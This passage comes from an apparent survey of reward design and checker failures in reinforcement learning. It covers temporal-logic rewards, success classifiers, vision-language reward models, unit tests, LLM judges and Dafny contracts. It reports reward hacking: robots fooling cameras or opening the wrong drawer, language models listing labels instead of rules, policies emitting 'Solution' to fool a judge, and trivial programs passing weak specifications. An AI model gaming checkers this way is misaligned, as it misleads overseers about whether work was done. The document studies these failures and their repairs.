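### A discount can favour the route that fails more often

Most learning algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying a reward received after t steps by γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1. Suppose the robot can cut through the lobby, which takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9, or use the service stairs, which take 20 steps and always succeed. With γ = 0.99, the lobby is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and the stairs are worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818. The robot learns to take the lobby and fails one delivery in ten. The stairs are worth more only if γ²⁰ > 0.9γ, which requires γ to be above about 0.9945.

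Adalat and colleagues show that the problem comes from ending attempts early. If every attempt lasts 20 steps and the reward comes at the end, the discount shrinks both values by the same factor, to about 0.736 for the lobby and 0.818 for the stairs, so the ranking is correct. If attempts end on success, the discount also rewards speed. Choosing γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H), where H is the length in steps of the longest possible attempt, keeps the discounted value of every policy within ξ of its true success probability. For ξ = 0.1, this minimum γ is about 0.9948 when H is 20 and about 0.9999 when H is 1,000.

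With a fixed deadline, the designer can set γ to 1. Without one, choosing γ is harder. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that most algorithms for discounted rewards become less stable as γ approaches 1, and that the γ a task needs depends on the environment's unknown dynamics. The manager could calculate 0.9945 only because she knew how long each route takes and how often it succeeds.

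Without a discount, an agent can also lose its incentive to finish the task. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent's action determines the next state and the formula requires it to reach state 1 eventually. The best achievable score is 1 at every moment, because the agent can always move to state 1 later. An agent that only picks actions that keep this score achievable can therefore stay in state 0 forever and end up with a score of 0. The paper proposes looking for a policy that achieves the best score in the least time.

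### Rewards for tasks that never end

A formula such as □◇d, which requires deliveries to continue forever, has no last step at which to give the reward. Its automaton uses a different acceptance condition, the Büchi condition, which accepts a trajectory if the automaton makes accepting transitions infinitely often. For □◇d, each delivery triggers an accepting transition.

An obvious scheme, giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, favors policies that make these transitions more frequently, although their frequency is not part of the formula. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) compare two policies in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The first is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns an average of 0.1 per step. The second makes accepting transitions at every step in half of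 its runs and never makes any in the other half, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.5 but earns an average of 0.5 per step.

Their counterexample to an earlier scheme by Sadigh and colleagues (2014) is less obvious. That scheme uses Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition consists of one or more pairs of transition sets, with a "bad" set and a "good" set in each pair. The automaton accepts a trajectory if, for at least one pair, the trajectory makes bad transitions only finitely often and some good transition infinitely often. The scheme builds a separate reward function for each pair, which penalises bad transitions and rewards good ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then maximising one of these rewards, with a large enough penalty, would yield such a policy.

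Hahn and colleagues test the claim on four cells arranged in a square. The agent starts in one corner and has to settle for ever in either of the two adjacent cells, without ever entering the opposite corner. It can rest, or it can "go", which takes it to one of the two cells next to its current one, here with probability ½ each. The right policy is to go once and then rest, and it always succeeds. But the Rabin automaton has one pair for each of the two good cells, so each reward function favours settling in only one of them. An agent that lands in the other good cell gains nothing by staying. It goes again, and half the time this takes it into the forbidden corner. Its chance x of settling in the favoured cell satisfies

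x = ½ + ½ × ½ × x,

which gives x = ⅔. The other reward function leads to the same result. Whichever one the designer chooses, the agent that maximises it fails a third of the time at a task it could always complete.

To fix this, Hahn and colleagues use a restricted kind of Büchi automaton, which has no pairs to choose between. After each accepting transition, the attempt ends with probability 1 − ζ and gives a reward of 1, and otherwise it continues. A policy that makes accepting transitions for ever is certain to receive the reward eventually. They prove that if ζ is close enough to 1, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

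How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the environment. Suppose one robot makes 20 deliveries and then stops for good, while another has a 0.8 chance of delivering forever and otherwise never delivers anything. The first never satisfies □◇d, but with ζ = 0.9 it earns 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88 on average, against 0.8 for the second. With ζ = 0.99 it earns only 0.18. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, an agent could choose a path that had many accepting transitions but led to a region with none. This path never satisfied the formula, but the learning algorithm's estimate of its success probability fell to 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

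A high ζ also makes the agent wait longer for its reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that this requires long training episodes, and propose a reshaped reward equivalent to a special form of discounting. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses a related method in which the discount varies with the state and depends on the Büchi condition, so that maximising the reward again maximises the probability of success.

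### Why finite experience gives no guarantee

Even if the translation is perfect, the designer still needs to know how much training is enough. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study when an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must be bounded by a polynomial in only 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

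Yang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trajectory determine whether it satisfies the formula. "The parcel is in room 12 within 100 steps" is finitary. Neither ◇p nor □¬c is, because no fixed number of steps can rule out a later arrival or a later collision.

The reason is that an unlikely event can decide everything. Suppose a robot has to get through a door with two buttons. Each press of the right button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the wrong one jams it permanently with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The best policy is to keep pressing the right button, which opens the door sooner or later however small p is. But the robot can't tell the buttons apart until something happens, and the chance that nothing happens in N presses is (1 − p)^N.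 Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this requires about 160 samples if p is 0.01, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. A designer who doesn't know p therefore can't choose a sample size that is certain to be enough.

A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has only 100 presses and p is one in a million, the right button opens the door with a probability of at most 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by no more than that.

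The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so an algorithm may still learn quickly in a particular building. But experiments also show the dependence on p. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on an environment like the one with the buttons. The number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

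### Three ways around the limit

One reply is to let the number of samples also depend on the ε-recurrence time, as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) do in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. Under any fixed policy that chooses its action from the current state alone, the system eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system has visited every state in such a set twice. By then, its past behaviour shows how it will continue to behave. Their algorithm explores because it treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it led to certain success. Given the recurrence time, it needs only polynomially many samples.

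Someone has to supply that number, though. Perez and colleagues give a worst-case upper bound for designers who know only the smallest transition probability. With ten states, a smallest transition probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps, but real recurrence times may be far shorter.

Another response is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that near-optimal policies can be learned from finitely many samples whenever the objective is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any ε there is a horizon H such that two trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted rewards meet this condition because late rewards hardly count. The formula ◇p does not, since two trajectories can agree for a million steps and then differ in whether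 the parcel arrives. Several automaton-based rewards from earlier work also meet the condition, but the learned policy is guaranteed to be good only under the substitute objective, so with γ = 0.99 an algorithm could still learn with high confidence to send the robot through the lobby.

The third option is to maximise the long-run average reward per step, which needs no discount. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) studies "optimality-preserving" translations, in which every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. Earlier work had shown that no such translation to discounted rewards exists for LTL in general. For average rewards, whether one exists depends on whether the reward can use memory.

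The paper's example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits the station once and then circles at home forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never leaves home, so no such reward can express the task. A reward machine, which is an automaton that outputs rewards, can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. The paper proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula. It also gives an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy, but only in the limit. The designer can't be sure at any point during training that the current policy is close to optimal, so the earlier impossibility result still holds.

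Kazemi and colleagues use average rewards to train an agent in a single run, without resetting it to a starting state. Their method covers only formulas that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, so it covers □◇d but not □¬c. In its basic form, it also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which would not hold for a robot that can fall down the stairs and break.

### Scoring the margin

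All these rewards can be too rare to learn from, like a reward for the amulet in NetHack. Quantitative semantics replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number called robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it. The size of the number measures the margin. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, "always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) uses robustness directly as a reward.

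To apply the rules, the manager needs measured quantities in place of p and c. Let x be the parcel's distance from the middle of room 12, which should end up below 1 metre, and let y be the distance to the nearest person, which should always exceed 0.5 metres. The formula becomes ◇□(x < 1) ∧ □(y > 0.5). Suppose the robot records three moments:

| Moment | x | Margin 1 − x | y | Margin y − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
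| 1 | 6.0 | −5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

For ◇□(x < 1), take the worst margin from each moment onward, which gives −5, −2 and 0.6, and then the maximum of these, 0.6. For □(y > 0.5), take the minimum margin, 0.3. The "and" takes the smaller of the two, so the robustness is 0.3 and the trajectory satisfies the formula. If the robot had stopped at the second moment, it would have scored −2, and if it had never left its starting point, −5. A binary reward gives 0 in both cases, while robustness tells the robot that it was better to move. (Partial credit in program verification serves the same purpose.)

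Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding obstacles. The arm learned faster with robustness than with hand-written rewards, and satisfied the formula by a larger margin. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) compares graded and Boolean versions of a reward monitor, which outputs a reward at every step. Task completion is scored from 0 to 100 percent, and the agent doesn't see the score. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum above a certain height, average completion during training was 4.84 percent with the Boolean monitor and 94.77 percent with the graded one. The score is also graded, which may favour the graded monitor in some tasks. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, for instance, it averages the same two quantities that the graded monitor uses.

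The advantage also depends on a good measure of progress. Adalat and Belardinelli conclude that the graded monitor consistently matches or beats the Boolean one, but in Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, the Boolean monitor reached 62.16 percent and the graded one 58.96. They observe that in such grids, simple distance measures ignore obstacles and can lead the agent to explore the wrong areas. A delivery robot could similarly press its parcel against the outside of room 12's back wall, close to the middle of the room but far from the door.

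### New ways to score well

Grading also changes what the agent maximises. Suppose that on four trips in five through the lobby, the robot stays 2.5 metres from everyone, a margin of 2, but on the fifth somebody steps within 0.3 metres of it, a margin of −0.2. In the back corridor it always passes people at 0.8 metres, a margin of 0.3. If the reward is the margin, the lobby averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.56 and the corridor averages 0.3. The robot therefore learns to use the lobby, where it violates the formula on a fifth of its trips, instead of the corridor, where it would never violate it. A binary reward given at the end of each trip would have ranked the routes correctly, with an average of 0.8 for the lobby and 1 for the corridor.

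Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge this problem in their own robustness-based reward. They prove that a policy's probability of success is at least its expected score, after penalties, divided by the highest possible score. If that maximum is 2, the bound guarantees a success probability of at least 0.78 for the lobby but only 0.15 for the corridor, even though the corridor always succeeds. The problem disappears in a deterministic environment where every starting state allows a positive score, because any policy that maximises the expected score is then certain to satisfy the specification.

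Taking the minimum also hides progress. While the parcel is far from room 12, the robot gains nothing by keeping further away from people, because the larger shortfall sets the score. Once the robot has come too close to somebody, nothing it does later can make the score positive again. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner reward progress on each parallel subgoal, with rewards designed to cancel out by the end, and penalize every further step spent in violation. Adalat and Belardinelli instead withhold all rewards after a safety violation or replace them with a fixed penalty. The agent then can't make up for a collision by doing good work afterwards, but it also has no reason to avoid a second one.

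The timing of graded rewards also matters. If a monitor rewards the current degree of satisfaction at every step and the attempt ends on success, an agent can earn more by staying just short of the goal. Waiting for 100 steps at a score of 0.9 earns 90, while finishing after 20 steps earns at most 20, since the maximum is 1 per step. The CoastRunners boat had a similar reason not to finish its race. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner avoid this by basing the main reward on the change in robustness from one step to the next, so that without discounting these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one.

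In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) do not maximise expected robustness because it may favour policies that often violate the specification. They return to an automaton and the probability of satisfying the specification, but add simulated noise to account for the margin. Each measured condition holds with some probability under random disturbances, so meeting it narrowly earns less reward than meeting it comfortably. In their simulations, this produced higher satisfaction rates than robustness-based rewards did.

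This approach gives the corridor a value of about 0.999 and the lobby about 0.80 when applied to the closest encounter on each trip, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The corridor correctly ranks higher, but the ranking depends on how much noise the designer chooses. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the values are about 0.56 and 0.77, so the robot chooses the lobby again.

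## Checkers that observe only part of the outcome: classifiers, tests and judges

So far, the reward has relied on a labelling function that was always correct about whether the parcel was in room 12 and whether the robot was touching anyone. A real labelling function has to infer these facts from a tag reader, a camera or some other source that records only part of what happened. The checker's verdict then depends only on this observation, so two trajectories that produce the same observation always get the same reward. If only one of them is in G, the checker gets one of them wrong. For example, a broken parcel and an intact one produce the same tag reading, so no program can distinguish them from that reading alone.

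Checkers also make mistakes about things they do observe. The program that processes a camera image may accept the wrong box even when the image clearly shows it on the floor of room 12. Correcting this error requires a better program rather than the additional sensor needed when information is missing.

### A success classifier as the reward

Suppose the manager replaces the tag reader with a camera. There is no simple rule for deciding from pixels whether the parcel is in place, so she collects photographs, labels each one as a success or a failure, and trains a classifier on them. Given a new image s, the classifier outputs a probability g(s) that it shows a success. The reward is 1 if g(s) exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, and 0 otherwise. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses log g(s) as the reward instead, because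 this value often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal. A policy can exploit the classifier's mistakes under either reward.

During training, a policy tries behavior unlike anything in the classifier's training images, and if that behavior happens to score well, the policy learns to repeat it. For example, if all the manager's failure photographs show an empty floor, the classifier may have learned to detect brown cardboard. A robot that tears a flap off the parcel and leaves it in front of the camera would then get its reward. The classifier could be 99 percent accurate on the photographs and still accept the flap, because training moves the policy away from the situations they show. According to Singh and colleagues, only a set of failure examples that covers the whole state space would rule this out.

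They trained a real robot arm with a classifier of this kind on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. The arm failed all ten trials of each task. These failures alone don't prove that the arm exploited the classifier, because a policy can also fail when rewards are too rare to learn from. In two of their three simulated tasks, most runs with the true success signal failed as well.

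*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) introduced the repair known as VICE, which takes the classifier's examples of failure from the policy being trained. VICE alternates between training the classifier to distinguish the user's examples of success from what the current policy produces and training the policy on the classifier's output. Once the robot discovers the cardboard flap, images of the flap enter the training set as failures and their score drops. The policy's real successes are labeled as failures too, but they look like the user's examples, so the classifier can't learn to reject them without rejecting the examples as well. VICE did better on every task than a classifier whose failures came from a random policy.

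Singh and colleagues extend VICE by having the robot ask the user questions. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the image with the highest success probability since the last question and asks whether it shows a success. They found that this worked better than the common alternative of asking about the images the classifier is least sure of. Only an image that the classifier accepts can be a false positive, and the policy is learning to reach high-scoring images. With 80 example images per task and between 25 and 75 questions, VICE with questions succeeded in every trial of all three tasks. VICE alone always succeeded with the cloth, placed the book in 60 percent of trials and never got the mug onto the coaster.

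The user answers the questions by looking at an image, however, so the answers can't include information that the camera missed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learn from people's feedback on their behaviour. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human evaluators knew what grasping looks like, but they couldn't tell the difference from that angle. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

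### False successes in recent robot experiments

A success check can often be wrong even when no policy is exploiting it. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that passed a cube from one hand to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. A scripted controller moved the arms, and Bedi varied the position and friction of the objects to cause failures. A simple check of the robot's joint data then judged whether each attempt succeeded. Of the 500 attempts that passed the check in each task, 47.6 percent of the cube transfers and 31.8 percent of the insertions had in fact failed.

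Bedi then trained two detectors to find these false successes. One used only joint velocities and found 97 percent of them in cube transfer and 65 percent in insertion. The other used a camera image and found 99 and 94 percent. The joint data in cube transfer therefore contained nearly all the necessary information, but the original check did not use it. Joint data would probably reveal less on a real robot, because the useful differences in velocity were about one part in a thousand and the simulated sensors had no noise.

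Many roboticists now use vision-language models, which process images and text together, as checkers. The designer can then describe the task in a sentence instead of collecting photographs. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. In one video, a robot held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, and the model gave it 5 out of 5. In another, a robot successfully opened a drawer, and the model gave it only 2. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model asked for a plain yes or no answered yes too often. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 made false positives much rarer, but a threshold can't remove the false positives that score above it.

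A policy trained with a reward model may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In one example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward for a robot learning to assemble a nut rose during training, although the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared several reward models on 40 tasks, training each policy from scratch without any other reward. Policies reached a success rate of at least 50 percent on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the reward model, and on 5 with Gemini. Most of the other policies learned behaviour that scored highly without solving the task. The models missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit when an object was merely close to its goal or lined up with it. These rewards were graded estimates of progress, but the same mistakes would also affect a yes-or-no verdict.

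Schroeder and colleagues trained their own reward model on videos that included failed and interrupted attempts, and it led to at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks. When they trained it only on videos of experts, agents exploited it much more, because it gave inflated scores to states that only looked close to the goal. The manager's classifier had the same weakness when her photographs of failures showed only an empty floor.

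### Opening the wrong drawer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) report in *ROBOMETER* that the RoboReward model often gave its maximum score to a robot that picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the error. In one experiment, training with RoboReward raised the success rate from 20 to 55 percent, while training with their own model, Robometer, raised it to 85 percent.

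Robometer has a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of the attempt. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, but the rate at which the arm opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. When the reward was the simulator's true success signal, the success rate rose by 13.9 points, and the change in wrong-drawer attempts was too small to distinguish from zero. Judged by the success rate alone, training on Robometer would have seemed to be going well.

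Robometer's usual test for ending an attempt is a binary check that the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In another set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that this check accepted 89 percent of the wrong-drawer attempts and only 73 percent of the successes. If the check had accepted the same proportions in the experiment above, wrong-drawer attempts would have made up 50 percent of accepted attempts before training and 53 percent afterwards, counting only these two kinds of attempt. That share would hardly have changed, although wrong-drawer attempts became over three-quarters more frequent.

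Standard measures of accuracy hide the problem because they average over all failures, most of which accomplish very little and are easy to recognise. Given a random success and a random failure from the attempts before training, Robometer scores the success higher about 85 percent of the time. When the failure is one in which the arm opened the wrong drawer, the figure drops to 54 percent, only slightly better than chance.

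Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule that holds exactly for an idealised form of gentle training. A kind of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32. Both therefore became more common, and attempts that achieved nothing became rarer. The designer can test a reward model this way before training by labelling one batch of attempts from the untrained policy and comparing the scores.

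They also used the rule to predict results in a task where the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a second cube. Before training, the policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacks of the wrong cube competed with correct ones. In the one arrangement where Robometer favoured the wrong cube's position, stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts. In the two arrangements where they had predicted no increase, the share fell from 18 percent to zero.

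Their repair works in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place and renders the images again. If the arm has opened the upper drawer, Robometer now receives images in which all the drawers look untouched. Luo and colleagues trained policies in simulation with each reward and then ran them on a physical robot, with 120 trials per condition:

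| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reward training) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True verdict from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The physical robot repeated what its policy had learned in simulation. After training on Robometer's ordinary score, it opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often as after training on the true verdict. When the training used re-rendered images, the two rates were about the same. This fix requires a simulator that can move objects back, so the manager could not apply it to images from her own camera.

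### Programs that cover only the tested inputs

Software tests leave out information in a similar way. A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones, so two programs that agree on those inputs get the same reward. Suppose the task is to write a function that determines whether a number is prime, and the tests check that 2 and 13 are prime and 9 isn't. This program passes:

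```python
def is_prime(n):
    answers = {2: True, 9: False, 13: True}
    return answers.get(n, False)
```

The program looks up the tested numbers in a list and returns "False" for everything else, so it is wrong about 7. Adding more fixed tests doesn't rule out this kind of exploit, because the program's author can always extend the list. An agent needs to know the tested inputs to write such a program deliberately, but task descriptions often include example tests.

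New random tests for each attempt are harder to anticipate. If a program is wrong on a fraction e of possible inputs, its chance of passing k independent random tests is (1 − e)^k. Between 1 and 1,000, the program above is wrong about 166 numbers, so it passes 20 random tests only about 3 percent of the time. Rarer errors are more likely to get through. A program that looks for divisors but stops just short of the square root would wrongly accept 4, 9, 25 and eight other squares of primes, and it passes the same 20 tests about 80 percent of the time. The fixed test with 9 would have caught it. (How to audit and strengthen a test suite is a separate question, and so is what happens when agents alter the tests themselves.)

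### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studied the same kind of exploit in language models. Each task describes a set of trains and their cars, with features such as colour, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. For example, if train0 has a red car and is eastbound, and train1 has a blue car and is westbound, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

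The ordinary checker applies the model's answer to the given trains and accepts it if every label is correct. It therefore also accepts an answer such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which contains no rule and can't label a new train. Helff and colleagues call such an answer a shortcut. Some models listed the eastbound trains. GPT-5 once produced something that looked more like a rule, under which a train was eastbound if it had any of the cars it listed by name.

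Isomorphic perturbation testing detects shortcuts by renaming all the trains and cars while keeping their features and labels, then applying the model's original answer to the renamed version. If train0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original names and fails on the new ones. The test requires only the model's answer, so it also works for models whose internal reasoning isn't public.

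The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks of increasing difficulty. The following table shows some of the results. The numbers of genuine rules are calculated from rounded percentages. The researchers assumed which OpenAI models were trained with RLVR.

| Model | RLVR | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | about 320 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | no | about 600 | 0 | 0% |
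| OLMo-3 32B | yes | about 450 | 0 | 0% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | about 385 | 13 | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | yes | about 550 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | yes | about 680 | 32 | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | yes | about 795 | 84 | 10% |
| GPT-5-nano | yes | about 470 | 368 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | yes | about 820 | 4 | under 1% |

None of the eight models without RLVR took a shortcut. Weak ability doesn't explain the difference, since OLMo-3 7B solved far fewer tasks than GPT-5-nano and also took no shortcuts. RLVR alone doesn't explain it either, because both OLMo-3 models were trained with it and neither took shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had a longer period of RLVR than OLMo-3 32B, took a few.

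GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the breakdown by difficulty). It also found many more genuine rules as effort increased. About 70 percent of the shortcuts at high effort came from the hardest quarter of the tasks. Helff and colleagues suggest that models fall back on a list when they can't find a rule. The ordinary checker still rewards a list but gives nothing for an honest failure.

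The models in this comparison differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and the other with the isomorphic checker. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both checkers on a scale up to 10. For the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, leaving them about 3.5 points apart by the end. For the other copy, the gap stayed close to zero. Since only the checker differed, this is good evidence that the ordinary checker caused the shortcuts and that the isomorphic checker prevented them.

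All of this evidence comes from one domain, logical rules about trains, and the controlled experiment used a fairly small model. Renaming catches only the shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead list the features of each eastbound train, as in "a train is eastbound if it has a red car followed by two short blue ones, or a green car followed by…", until the answer covers every example. Such an answer would pass both checkers but predict little about new trains. The task instructions ask for a minimal rule, which would exclude this answer, but neither checker tests whether a rule is minimal.

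### Judge models that accept empty answers

In many tasks, a correct answer can take too many forms for a simple program to check, so designers often use a second language model as a judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a judge that receives a question, a correct reference answer and the response of the model in training. The judge replies "yes" if the response agrees with the reference, which gives a reward of 1, and "no" otherwise. Unlike in the example of the hand that only appeared to grasp something, the judge has all the information it needs.

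Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and contained only openings such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", yet the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently rewarded them. They then tested many judges on ten such responses, including a colon and a single blank space. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51 percent of the time on average, Llama3-70B 66 percent and GPT-4o 10 percent, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1 percent. The stronger judges were less reliable on other questions. For example, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8 percent of the time on a second set.

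These rates help explain the collapse. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, accepted the single word "Solution" for 69 percent of the questions in the first set. Even if the judge recognised every correct answer, a model that could solve half the questions would earn an average of 0.5 by trying to answer them and 0.69 by writing "Solution" every time.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably reduce false positives and sometimes increased them. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones, and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model accepted only 9 percent of the empty responses in the first set. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped substantially.

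Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on an existing set of 160,000 labelled responses plus 20,000 responses from another model, each cut to its first sentence and labelled as wrong. None of these fragments matched the ten test responses, but the new judges rejected the test responses almost every time, with false-positive rates of at most about 5 percent on the first two sets of questions. Their verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched people's. Like VICE, this repair gives the checker examples of failures that a policy might produce. But VICE keeps adding new failures as the policy changes, whereas these judges learned from a fixed collection.

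A policy can find responses that the checker's designers did not anticipate. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps for tasks such as sending messages and booking taxis. Its checker takes every action that changes something and compares it with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details such as the identity of an email, and uses a judge model only for flexible parts such as the text of a message. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, the hacked share (the fraction of accepted attempts that were wrong) was 1 percent for the full checker and 47 percent for a judge model alone.

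When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with an early version of the full checker, the agent found an exploit in tasks that required looking something up. The only action to check in these tasks is the final message to the user, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to put increasingly complicated strings resembling computer code into its messages, and the judge accepted them as correct answers. In later experiments, the researchers had the judge also assess the style of each message in every task, which stopped the exploit.

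## Proof checkers and specifications that say the wrong thing

A proof checker accepts a program only after mechanically checking a proof that the program meets its specification on every possible input. It can also check proofs of mathematical theorems. A lookup table of primes can pass any fixed list of tests, but it can't pass a proof checker that has the right specification, because there are no untested inputs left to exploit. But the specification may still differ from what its author meant.

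Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny programmer gives each method a contract, made up of "requires" clauses (conditions on the inputs) and "ensures" clauses (conditions on the result). Dafny translates the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. For the prime-number function, the contract could be:

```dafny
ensures result <==> n >= 2 && forall d :: 2 <= d < n ==> n % d != 0
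```

The result is "true" exactly when n is at least 2 and no integer from 2 to n − 1 divides it. No finite list of primes satisfies this specification.

Lean is a proof assistant used mainly for mathematics. A person or an AI system states a theorem in Lean's formal language and writes a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows Lean's rules. Most of this work builds on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

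A proof checker can produce a false positive in three ways. The formal statement may differ from the claim its author had in mind. The proof may bypass the check, for instance by introducing the theorem as an axiom. Or the checker may have a bug that lets an invalid proof through.

### Programs that satisfy weak contracts

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs. Each task came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, and gave the model a contract that its program had to meet. A program received full reward if Dafny verified it and partial reward if it compiled but failed verification. On held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 2.2 percent before training to a peak of 58.1 percent at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 53.9 percent, although the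 reward on the training tasks had climbed to 75.2 percent.

To find out where the gains came from, Tan read the model's answers to five held-out tasks that had been logged throughout training. One of them was called "Cowbell Packing". With the variables renamed and a condition on the inputs left out, its contract and the solution look like this:

```dafny
method CowbellPacking(n: int, k: int, sizes: seq<int>) returns (answer: int)
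  ensures answer >= 0
{
  answer := 0;
}
```

The contract requires only a non-negative result, so a program that always returns zero satisfies it. Dafny correctly accepts this program, even though it doesn't solve the exercise.

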